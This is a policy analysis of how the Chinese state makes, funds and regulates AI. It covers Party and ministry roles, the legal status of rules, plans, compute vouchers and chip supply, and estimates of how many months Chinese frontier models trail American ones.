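# China's use of AI for national power, and what it means for AI safety law

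## How the Chinese state makes AI policy

China's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the plans, laws, regulations and technical standards that the Communist Party and the government use to promote, steer and limit the technology. The leadership wants AI to bring economic growth, control at home, military strength and influence abroad. Regulators have issued many binding rules on AI, but China has no single national law covering it. This policy raises the questions of whether a state that wants power from AI also wants to restrain it by law, and how other governments should respond. Politicians in Washington and Brussels often argue about China when they debate their own AI laws.

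The hardest part of the question concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To make them, developers need compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Some developers keep a finished model on their own servers, while others publish it as an open-weight model. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose trained parameters outsiders can download, modify and deploy, even if the training data stay private. Severe risks are large-scale harms from advanced AI. The main ones are help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

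### Who decides

The Party has final authority over AI policy. Its commissions, led by senior leaders, set the direction, and the ministries below them work out the details. Sheehan's 2026 guide to this bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, describes two commissions that matter for AI. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission was once chaired by Xi Jinping and is now chaired by his chief of staff, Cai Qi. The Central Science and Technology Commission took its present form in 2023, and IGCC (2025), a University of California institute, sees it as a tightening of Party command over science.

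Direction from Xi can quickly reach the bodies that write technical standards. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) reported that Xi put four questions to a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, including how people can get along with thinking machines and how to ensure security once algorithms take part in decisions. Two months later TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity and AI security standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The preface presents the document as part of the search for correct answers to AI's four "questions of the times".

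The State Council, China's cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, issues the major development plans for AI. The National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, approves the five-year plans in full session, and its Standing Committee passes most laws. Sheehan observes that almost all AI regulations have come from the ministries and agencies, which are a tier below. So documents that promote AI tend to come from more senior bodies than those that restrict it.

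The most important agency in that lower tier is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and AI services. It is also the office of the cyberspace commission, which puts it close to the top leadership. For most of the past five years it focused mainly on "content security", the danger that algorithms and chatbots would disrupt the state's existing controls on what people read. Over the past two years or so, by Sheehan's account, the CAC and the bodies under it have also paid attention to AI-enabled cyber attacks, psychological harm and the risks of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own).

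The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning body, whose job is to promote growth, came late to AI policy. After OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 exposed a gap with the United States, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Nobody announced this, and Sheehan cannot confirm how the coordination works or whether it works well. The NDRC has appeared as the second signatory on key regulations since mid-2023, which is one outward sign of its new role.

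The Ministry of Science and Technology led AI policy in the early years and now serves as the office of the science commission, advising on long-term strategy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses, co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, handles law enforcement.

China's local governments have less freedom than American states. *China's AI Policies* (Jernite, Chen and colleagues) notes that under the country's Legislation Law, a local regulation that contradicts national law is invalid. But local governments spend money, compete for companies and try out policies, and the central government often watches a local trial before it acts nationally. *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk by Ng, counted six provincial-level jurisdictions with policies on large models or more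 general AI. These policies mostly promoted AI, with some provisions on ethics and safety testing.

### The ladder of instruments

The type of a Chinese AI document determines whether it can compel a company to act. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* sorts the rules into general legislation, administrative measures and technical standards. The law firm HSF Kramer gives examples at each level. The rules can also be divided slightly more finely, into five levels.

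| Instrument | Who issues it | Example | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | NPC or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, with AI provisions in force since 1 January 2026 | Regulators, police and courts |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Regulation on Network Data Security Management | The responsible ministries and agencies |
| Ministry rule | CAC, often with other ministries | Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) | CAC and the ministries that co-sign |
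| Technical standard | TC260 and other standards bodies | Basic security requirements for generative AI services | Mostly nobody directly; regulators use it as a reference |
| Voluntary framework | TC260 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Nobody |

A policy document's title usually indicates its legal force. In zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of official documents since 2017, "measures" and "provisions" are mostly ministry rules, a "framework" is a recommendation, and a "draft for comments" is not yet in force. The authorities do enforce binding rules. HSF Kramer reports that they took down more than 3,500 AI products during the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse.

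Documents low in the legal hierarchy matter more than their status suggests, because binding rules depend on them for detail. Ng's talk describes how this works for generative AI. A binding rule requires developers of generative AI services to register with the CAC and to complete a safety self-assessment first. The rule is vague about what the assessment must cover, so in practice developers largely followed a technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024, even though it carried no penalties of its own.

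The same episode shows that a concern can be dropped as guidance is turned into a national standard. In the February document, TC260 advised developers to watch for long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but gave no concrete tests for them. The committee's first draft of a more authoritative national standard based on that document, in May 2024, did not specify those risks.

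Frameworks rank lower still, but they contain Chinese officials' most open writing about severe risks. In the preface to Framework 3.0, TC260 describes AI as already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and asks whether the technology's speed and direction might escape human foresight and control. One of the framework's governing principles is to prevent loss of control. Another makes promoting innovation the "first priority", which is unusual near the front of a safety document and suggests that officials pursue safety subject to that priority.

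Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview that the framework is not mandatory law, but that regulators can measure companies against it (华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the previous version drew on leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, and Sheehan reports that its list of risks now serves as the roadmap for new batches of technical standards. The frameworks are therefore a reasonable guide to what regulators may ask for later, but not evidence of what they ask for now.

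A vice minister of industry said in August 2026 that China had nearly 200 "key standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). Chinese AI standards cover hardware, software and industrial applications as well as security, so the total could be this large even if very few of them address severe risks.

National plans do not fit in the hierarchy of legal rules, because they bind officials rather than companies. Jernite and colleagues explain that under the Law on National Development Planning, ministries and local governments must draw up their own arrangements to match the five-year plan, and central funds go first to its major projects. Plans affect developers through contracts, subsidies and the priorities of the officials they deal with. A safety clause in a plan does not place a legal duty on developers, though it may well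 lead a ministry to write one.

### Three documents, 2017 to 2026

The State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. HSF Kramer summarizes its goals as making China the world leader in AI by 2030, building a trillion-yuan industry (about 150 billion dollars), and giving China a leading part in defining ethical norms and standards. Xinhua put the core AI industries at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, so by official figures China met the industry-size target early, provided both figures cover the same industries.

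The plan dates from a permissive period. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how the science ministry led, provinces and cities competed with subsidies and research parks, and the CAC had a marginal role. Officials then thought of AI as a set of separate applications, such as face recognition, speech recognition and factory automation, and were not planning for a general-purpose model that could write, program and advise.

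Singer and Sheehan describe the period that followed as a swing between growth and control. From 2020 the leadership felt technologically strong and the economy could bear tighter control, so the CAC gained power and the first binding rules on algorithms appeared. ChatGPT and a bad economy then shifted the priority back to growth. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft rule on generative AI that would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data, which no developer could do. Scholars objected in public, the search company Baidu lobbied in private, and the final version in July was softer. Singer and Sheehan conclude that leaders generally use technology for growth when they feel behind and reassert control when they feel ahead.

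This theory is attractive, but it rests on only a handful of policy shifts in eight years. If it is right, it would answer half of the opening question, because it implies that China restrains AI only when it feels confident. Singer and Sheehan themselves stress that technological confidence and economic health rose and fell together until 2025, so the history before then cannot show which of them moved policy. The two diverged only in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model while the economy stayed weak.

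The leadership's next large step was on the side of growth. In August 2025 the State Council (2025) issued the opinions known as AI Plus, a programme to put AI to use in six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The targets concern adoption:

- By 2027, the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents is to exceed 70%.
- By 2030, the rate is to exceed 90%, with the "intelligent economy" a major source of growth.
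- By 2035, China is to have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society.

The opinions do not define the rate. Reaching 70 per cent of people would be very different from reaching 70 per cent of firms or of devices, so officials will have some room to declare success. The NDRC coordinates the work.

The State Council addresses risk in the last two of the fourteen numbered policy items. It promises to advance legislative work on AI's "healthy development", improve the existing security assessments and filing system, and set up monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The dangers it lists include opaque models, hallucinations (confident false statements) and algorithmic bias. These are mostly defects that would make people and businesses reluctant to use AI, as one would expect in a programme to promote its adoption.

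The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, has more authority. The NPC adopted it at the close of its 5–12 March 2026 session, as Janes reported. By then AI had become central. Martin Chorzempa, writing in DigiChina's collection of expert comment, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter aisafetychina, reports only 30 mentions, but it also reports a marked rise, and a shift from treating AI as a research field to treating it as something to deploy.

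The development half fills two chapters. In EUCLERA's English version, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, they cover national clusters of computing power, feasibility studies for very large ones, high-end chips, a hardware and software base that does not depend on foreigners, and the extension of AI Plus to everything from crop breeding to public security. The phrase "exploring pathways towards general AI" drew particular notice abroad. The Chinese term for "general AI" can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most mental work, or general-purpose AI. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* interprets the phrase as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, and "exploring" as a sign that the leadership doubts there is only one route. Johanna Costigan,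 in the DigiChina collection, adds that the government's annual work report for 2026 left the term out.

The control half is essentially one paragraph of chapter 14, although related language appears elsewhere. That paragraph provides for stronger algorithm registration, transparency and security assessment, rules on how liability falls among developers, operators and users, and risk management throughout a system's life, including monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The only AI risks it lists are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. The chapters on national security and public safety cover food, energy, finance, cybersecurity and disasters, and include a promise to regulate biotechnology research strictly, but they mention no risks from AI.

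That omission is odd, because the Party had already listed AI safety beside biological security and natural disasters. Ng recounts that a Central Committee plenum proposed oversight systems for AI safety in July 2024, and that the list appeared in the official study materials, which had Xi among their editors. aisafetychina suggests, charitably, that a five-year plan does better to set up general systems than to list particular dangers. This is partly persuasive, since registration and pre-release assessment could address severe risks as well as forbidden content. Ng suggested in 2024 that regulators could simply add a question about biological weapons to the self-assessment. But the drafters did name three dangers, all of them familiar problems of information and data.

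Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor writing in the DigiChina collection, notes that the plan also endorses "trigger-based regulation", under which officials let a technology develop and step in quickly once concrete harm appears. Zhang thinks this approach helped China's internet companies grow, and notes that sudden interventions can also frighten investors. The approach suits deepfakes fairly well, since the first victims alert the regulator and the damage is limited. But with loss of control over AI, or an AI-assisted biological attack, the first harm clear enough to trigger regulation could already be catastrophic.

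## How the state pays for, supplies and spreads AI

China's plans bind officials, not companies, so officials have to influence developers by offering capital, cheap compute and public contracts. Much of this support comes from cities and provinces, and much of it goes to firms that apply AI rather than to the few that build frontier models.

### Capital

The best-known source of money is the national AI industry investment fund, which has 60 billion yuan (about 9 billion dollars). By October 2026 the fund had disclosed three direct investments, all in leading model companies, according to 财新网's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目* (2026). It put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek's first funding round, which valued the company at 350 billion yuan. It joined a round that valued Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, at 35 billion dollars. It also paid 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14% of the mainland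 business of Kling, a video generator owned by the platform Kuaishou.

The fund's stake in DeepSeek is less than 0.3% of the company. A stake that small gives the fund few shareholder rights, and DeepSeek could presumably have raised the money elsewhere. The company mainly gains a public sign of state backing. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing for Asia Society, thinks DeepSeek's valuation rests partly on the expectation that the state will underwrite its success. Graylin also found that central and local governments both want equity in start-ups, but that firms with plans abroad often resist because state ownership can put them at a disadvantage there.

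The policy banks, which lend for government purposes, provide far larger sums, though only part of the money reaches AI. Three of them finished placing 800 billion yuan of "new policy financial instruments" in October 2026, up from 500 billion the year before (张 and 刘, 2026, *2026年8000亿元新型政策性金融工具完成投放*, Xinhua). This money counts as a project's own capital. A data centre developer with too little capital may struggle to borrow, so the policy bank fills the gap and other lenders can then provide the rest. The instruments cover roughly 7% of the projects' combined planned investment of about 11.6 trillion yuan.

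The banks do not report AI funding separately. China Development Bank, for instance, put 179 billion yuan into a group of fields that includes AI, the digital economy, low-carbon projects, biomedicine and consumption. Adding the comparable groups at the other two banks gives a total of about 440 billion yuan. This is an upper limit for AI, and the actual amount is surely well below it.

Local governments add their own money. Shenzhen's AI office said in February 2025 that the city and its districts would raise 4.5 billion yuan in policy funds that year, as reported in 环球网's *深圳将发布人形机器人专项政策,企业最高可获得1000万元“训力券”* (2025). Provinces and cities also run investment funds, often called guidance funds because officials hope private investors will follow the funds into the same companies.

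### What a compute voucher pays

A compute voucher is a local government's promise to pay part of a firm's bill for rented computing. Shenzhen issued its first batch, worth nearly 200 million yuan, to about 40 firms in March 2025, according to Sun (2026), *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*. In January 2026, eight central ministries endorsed vouchers in a joint guideline on AI in manufacturing.

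The terms vary widely from place to place. Shenzhen's science and technology bureau, 深圳市科技创新局 (2025), pays up to half of a bill, or more for very young firms. The inland province of Jiangxi pays at most a fifth and had only 30 million yuan for its whole 2026 round, according to 江西发改's *8月31日截止！江西2026年算力券（数据券）兑现启动* (2026). Shanghai's Qingpu district advertised its scheme as a train about to leave the station in 绿色青浦's *来不及解释了，快上车* (2026). The city of Beijing issued its first compute vouchers, aimed at small firms, in September 2026, according to 北京青年报's *北京首次发放“算力创新券”* (2026). Hangzhou's Binjiang district offers the most generous rate; 孟, 肖 and 涂 (2026) covered the district for the city's newspaper in *算力补贴“无感”到账，AI创业“轻装”上阵*.

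| Place | Share of the bill paid | Yearly cap per user | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou, Binjiang district | 60% | Not reported | 孟 and colleagues |
| Shenzhen | Up to 50%, or 60% for firms under a year old | 10 million yuan | 深圳市科技创新局 |
| Beijing, Yizhuang zone | 30%, or 40% on Chinese chips | 20 million yuan | Sun |
| Shanghai, Qingpu district | Up to 30% | 15 million yuan | 绿色青浦 |
| Beijing, city scheme | Up to 25% | 200,000 or 500,000 yuan | 北京青年报 |
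| Jiangxi province | Up to 20% | 1 million yuan | 江西发改 |

Under Shenzhen's published rules, an eight-month-old start-up that rents 2 million yuan of compute to train a model can get a voucher for 60% of the bill, or 1.2 million yuan. It is eligible because the bill is above the 500,000 yuan minimum, and it gets the 60% rate because it is under a year old. A two-year-old firm with the same contract would get at most 1 million yuan. The younger firm's voucher would reach the cap of 10 million yuan with a contract of about 16.7 million.

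To qualify, the start-up must be a legal entity operating in Shenzhen. It must submit the compute contract, its accounts (or, for a firm this young, a report verifying its capital), a tax certificate, and proof that the project leader and two main team members work full time in the city. It may not pay an agent to apply on its behalf. If other public funds already cover more than half of the contract, it gets nothing. The bureau (深圳市科技创新局) kept the main conditions in its application checklist for the following year, *2026年度深圳市训力券形式审查要点*.

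The start-up can use the voucher only with an approved provider, which must be equipped to serve Shenzhen and able to supply at least 300 petaflops, roughly the output of 300 Nvidia H100 chips (深圳市科技创新局, 2025). The start-up gives the provider the voucher, and the provider claims the 1.2 million yuan from the city once the work is complete. To do so, the provider must submit invoices, proof of the start-up's own payment, records of the service and interim results of the training (深圳市科技创新局, 2026). The two companies must have no ownership ties, which makes it harder for sister firms to fake a sale.

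The city does not require repayment or shares. In return, it can hope that the company will hire and pay tax in Shenzhen, and that the data centres serving the city will gain paying customers.

Two Hangzhou firms described the effect of the compute subsidy to 孟 and colleagues. Qiwan Zhichuang, a video-generation company with a core team of eight, spends nearly 90% of its operating budget on compute. If all of that spending qualifies, a 60% subsidy would cut its operating costs by more than half. Shenru Yunjing, which sells software for writing tenders, received a little over 20,000 yuan in October 2026. Its compute bill is some tens of thousands of yuan a month. Binjiang pays the subsidy as credit on the firms' Alibaba Cloud accounts, and the firms fill in almost no forms.

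These success stories come from a local paper, so we can't assume they are typical. Qiwan moved from Shanghai to Hangzhou in August after comparing several cities. Hangzhou gained a company that Shanghai lost, and it is hard to see what China as a whole got for the money, so some voucher spending must simply pay firms to move.

### Chips, data centres and power

A voucher is worth little without suitable compute to rent. According to 央视新闻's *工信部：推动“人工智能+制造”赋能新型工业化* (2026), the industry ministry put China's AI computing capacity at 2,592 exaflops in October 2026 and said it would set up nodes to connect separate computing centres. Since 2022 the national "East Data, West Compute" programme has steered data centres towards western provinces, where land and electricity cost less. Sun notes that the government's 2026 work report also called for coordination between computing and electricity.

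Total capacity is a poor guide to what a developer can use. 中国信息通信研究院, a research institute under the industry ministry, warned in April in its *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026) that scattered and incompatible hardware, network bottlenecks and a mismatch between supply and demand increasingly hold the industry back. Cheap power in the west does not help a company much if its software runs on a different make of chip, or if its users need instant answers and the data centre is two thousand kilometres away.

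Chips are the tightest limit on China's AI. People in the industry told Graylin in July 2026 that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Chinese developers therefore still train frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell class of hardware, which they use through partners abroad. Huawei tries to compensate by joining many weaker chips into one machine, such as its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 of them. Graylin judges this an expensive but workable way to train models, though much less effective at lowering the cost of running them for users. Engineers also lose time adapting models to Chinese chips.

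Quantity is a separate problem and is harder to measure. Huawei does not publish how many AI chips it makes, and the ministry's total of 2,592 exaflops does not separate Chinese chips from foreign ones. There are indirect signs that Chinese factories do not make enough. Graylin's contacts wanted access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and thought China was about five years from a usable version of the most advanced chipmaking machines.

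China's leadership wants domestic AI chips. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, Trump said that Xi favours self-reliance in AI chips, and senior Chinese leaders stepped up their inspections of computing sites, according to Digitimes' *China hardens AI self-reliance push after Trump-Xi talks*. In August a vice minister of industry promised support for developing high-end training chips and more investment from AI funds, according to 中国证券报's *工信部：推动人工智能基金汇聚金融“活水”* (2026).

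Local subsidies also push buyers toward Chinese chips. Beijing's Yizhuang zone repays 40% of a firm's bill for renting compute on Chinese chips and 30% on others. Hangzhou's 2024 scheme paid 30% and 20%. After the subsidy, a firm in Yizhuang pays 7 million yuan for either 10 million yuan of foreign compute or about 11.7 million yuan of Chinese compute. Chinese compute can therefore cost up to about 17% more for the same job before it becomes the more expensive choice.

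Sun argues that such subsidies tie firms to the state because the more they build on subsidised Chinese compute, the harder it becomes to leave, and American chip restrictions strengthen this effect by removing the alternative. That is plausible for small firms but much less convincing for frontier developers. Yizhuang caps its subsidy at 20 million yuan, which a firm reaches once it spends 67 million yuan renting foreign chips. Above that, it receives the same 20 million whichever chips it rents (assuming one cap for both), so the bonus for Chinese chips no longer affects its choice. Sun accepts that the mechanism works only while Chinese chips are good enough to train competitive models. If Graylin is right about where frontier training takes place, that condition is already close to failing for the largest developers.

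### The state as customer

Public bodies can also be a new product's first buyers. 第一财经's *上海：依法依规开展算力补贴，推广发放“算力券”“模型券”“语料券”* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Shanghai's planners encouraged universities, research institutes and state-owned firms to use computing capacity that private companies had built. A Shenzhen district invited bids for AI servers in a specification, *项目需求书*, that cites both the city's AI industry and the computerisation of its government. Police forces also buy AI. Hong Kong's government tested a document assistant built on a local model, and Asia Society reports that the trial had spread to more than 70 departments by April 2025.

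For industry, the ministry's role is more to connect companies with each other. By October 2026 it had held nearly 30 events that paired more than 5,000 companies with suppliers or customers, and had published over 1,000 recommended uses of AI in 20 branches of manufacturing, from steel to consumer electronics.

Sun describes Chinese AI firms as dependent on government and state-enterprise clients. Graylin, by contrast, writes that model developers earn little inside China from text models and general assistants, though video generation is an exception, and that a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad. Public orders may well sustain the companies that install AI in factories and offices, but do not seem to pay for frontier models.

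### Evidence on results

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), by the economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng and colleagues, compares the AI firms backed by government and private venture capital funds in China. Government funds spread their money more widely across the country. They chose firms with weaker early signs of success, yet those firms later grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Private investors tended to follow the government funds, especially when a firm looked unpromising and its local government had invested in it directly.

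The economists' explanation is that local officials know things about local firms that distant investors do not. Their result challenges the view that the state only wastes money, but it comes from a comparison rather than an experiment. Firms that start from a low base can grow quickly in percentage terms without becoming important. A city that owns part of a company can also give it contracts, data and permits, so its growth may reflect favours more than good judgement.

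In *Full Stack* (2025), Kyle Chan and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, expected state support for research, talent, compute and applications to speed up China's AI progress. But they credited private technology companies with most of the growth so far.

Official figures suggest that AI adoption is fast but shallow. The industry ministry says that more than 30% of larger manufacturers used AI in 2025, and that China had over 6,600 AI companies by mid-2026. It expects the core AI industry to have passed 750 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to 钛媒体's *今年上半年中国人工智能核心产业规模预计超7500亿元* (2026). If the second half only matches that, the year's total will be about a quarter above 2025's 1.2 trillion yuan.

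"Used AI" can mean very little, though. Wei Liang, vice president of the institute that wrote the April report on compute, said at an event in October that nearly half of all "AI Plus" uses had stayed at the pilot stage. Experts there complained that companies were blindly following fashion, that projects were duplicated, and that nobody managed to repeat successes elsewhere. Duplication is likely when many cities subsidise the same industry at once. In robotics, for example, more than 200 firms exhibited in Shanghai in July, and participants expected many of them to fail or merge within two years.

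It is hard to tell waste from success here. Jernite and colleagues counted the organisations that had released an original open-weight model of at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025, and found 15 in China and four in the United States. The count leaves out American companies that keep their large models private, so it doesn't show which country is ahead. It does suggest that China has many developers able to build large models, and some will probably prove surplus.

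All of this is small beside American private capital. In June 2026 investors valued OpenAI at 852 billion dollars and Anthropic at 965 billion, according to Jernite and colleagues. Together they are worth about twenty times as much as DeepSeek and Moonshot combined. Sun cites researcher Lennart Heim's estimate that the United States has ten times China's computing capacity. Vouchers are too small to close a gap of that size. They add up to about 680 million yuan, or 100 million dollars, counting the annual budgets in Yizhuang and Hangzhou, Shenzhen's first batch, Jiangxi's round and Wuhan's planned 100 million yuan, reported in 第一财经's *武汉拟发1亿元“算力券”，让算力像水电一样用得起* (2026).

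The US government also spends public money, mostly as a buyer. Major federal agencies committed about 7 billion dollars to cloud computing contracts in the 2022 fiscal year, nearly as much as the whole Chinese AI fund, although much of the federal money paid for ordinary computing. The US government buys from a few very large companies that private investors have already financed, while Chinese officials spread smaller sums over thousands of firms.

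### Who would lose from strict rules

Graylin reports that China's regional leaders are accountable for jobs, growth in business and the tax base, innovation, and social stability. A law that delayed powerful models until they had passed tests for severe risks would probably hurt a local leader's record on the first three. It would help with stability only by preventing a disaster that has not happened, and leaders get little credit for that. The same incentives favor chatbot censorship much more strongly, because a political scandal threatens stability and superiors notice it at once.

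Developers told Graylin that they already find the existing rules burdensome, so they have their own reasons to object to new ones. The state now owns shares in some of these companies, so a rule that lowered their value would also cost a public fund money. City governments with data centres to fill would not want training runs delayed.

Yet this opposition depends heavily on what a law covers. A start-up that rents 2 million yuan of compute is far from the frontier, so a law confined to the most capable models would not apply to it. Such a law would directly burden perhaps a dozen companies and the few cities that host them. A broad law with duties for everyone who builds or uses AI would threaten thousands of subsidised firms in nearly every province. Local interests therefore better explain why China has no general AI law than why it has no narrow law on severe risks.

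Officials can also attach conditions to state support without passing a new law. Shenzhen's voucher rules require projects that raise questions of research ethics or technological safety to comply with national rules and attach any approvals they need. The 2026 redemption guide lists AI among the fields concerned. The city's separate "model vouchers" pay only for the use of models registered with the CAC. Shenzhen could add Ng's proposed question about biological weapons to either scheme. But the companies most likely to build a dangerous model need the subsidy least, so the condition would mostly apply to firms less likely to build one.

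The growth ministries also support some AI safety work and regulation. In August the industry ministry's plans included risk monitoring, a database of AI vulnerabilities and research on aligning AI with human values, alongside chips and investment funds. On 3 November 2026 a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology promised that the NDRC would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law, as reported in 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

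## How near China is to the most advanced AI, and whether it aims to get there first

The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. The next day, the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the race level, while other analysts thought the model was still about six months behind. They had seen much the same test results, and differed mainly in which tests they trusted and how they used scores to estimate the time gap.

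How close China is to the frontier is a separate question from whether its government is trying to get there first. A country can stay close behind without trying to lead, because following takes fewer resources than leading, and a shortage of chips can hold back even a government that badly wants to be first.

### How a test score becomes a number of months

When one country is said to trail another in AI by some number of months, the figure is usually the time since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best model today. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which is much less certain because it is a forecast.

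Both require a single scale for models that took different tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, borrows a method from exam design called item response theory. It treats a model as a student with ability θ and a task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales them so that each 200-point increase in ability triples the odds of success.

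In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May, the Chinese model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference means GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. CAISI put the gap at eight months because DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's published results implied a gap of only two months. The choice of tests explains most of the difference from CAISI's estimate. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because developers can tune a model for a public test, deliberately or not, and because CAISI committed to its tests before it saw any results.

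The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests in its Capabilities Index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 percent, but a percentage like that is a poor guide to how long China would take to close it. Raising a test score from 50% to 53% barely changes the odds of success, while raising it from 96% to 99% multiplies them by about four and may take a new generation of models.

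### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was at the frontier on some kinds of work. It ranked first in front-end web coding on a leaderboard where people vote for the result they prefer, with 1,679 points to 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, placed it behind only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its general index.

The Chinese model Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models solved close to 90%, according to The Decoder. Its developer, Moonshot, had published results on 35 tests, but scaling01 points out that none covered cyber attacks, biology or serious mathematics. Moonshot admitted to "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with the top two American models, as quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting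 Silicon Valley*.

British and American government testers measured how well the Chinese model Kimi K3 could carry out cyber attacks, an ability that matters for safety law. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

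Any single number for the gap is an average that depends on the index used. scaling01 calculated the backward-looking gap on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, where agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight, Kimi K3 was less than two months behind. On Epoch's index, which accounts for how hard each test is, the gap was about five months.

Other estimates relied more on judgement. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months and most likely six. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. DeepSeek's researchers, who have little reason to overstate a domestic rival's progress,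 discussed the gap internally in October, and Parekh (2026), in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, gives their estimate, which comes from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

| Who | What they compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber attacks | 4 to 7 |
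| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, Epoch index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Interconnects, July 2026 | Kimi K3, judgement | 3 to 5 |
| Mowshowitz, July 2026 | Kimi K3, judgement | At least 4, probably 6 |
| DeepSeek researchers, October 2026 | Best models of each country | 3 to 6 |

The British figures in the table come from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. A reasonable estimate is that China was four to six months behind in general ability when Kimi K3 appeared. The gap was wider in hard mathematics, and there was no gap in web design.

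Even with one index, converting a score gap into months is shaky, because the result depends on how fast the best models are improving. By October, Fable 5 scored 163 on Epoch's index and Kimi K3 scored 158, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, which would make the five-point gap worth about four months. But it also found that open-weight models released in 2026 trailed closed ones by an average of eight points and four months. That implies a pace of about two points a month, at which five points would be worth only two and a half months.

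### What the months leave out

Analysts date a model from its release, but developers have it earlier. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, but its employees had been using a version since 24 February. Counting from that date adds six weeks to the American lead. Kimi K3 was well short of Mythos Preview, so the backward-looking gap does not account for that model. scaling01's forward-looking estimate does. If the trend up to July continued, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, eleven months after its announcement.

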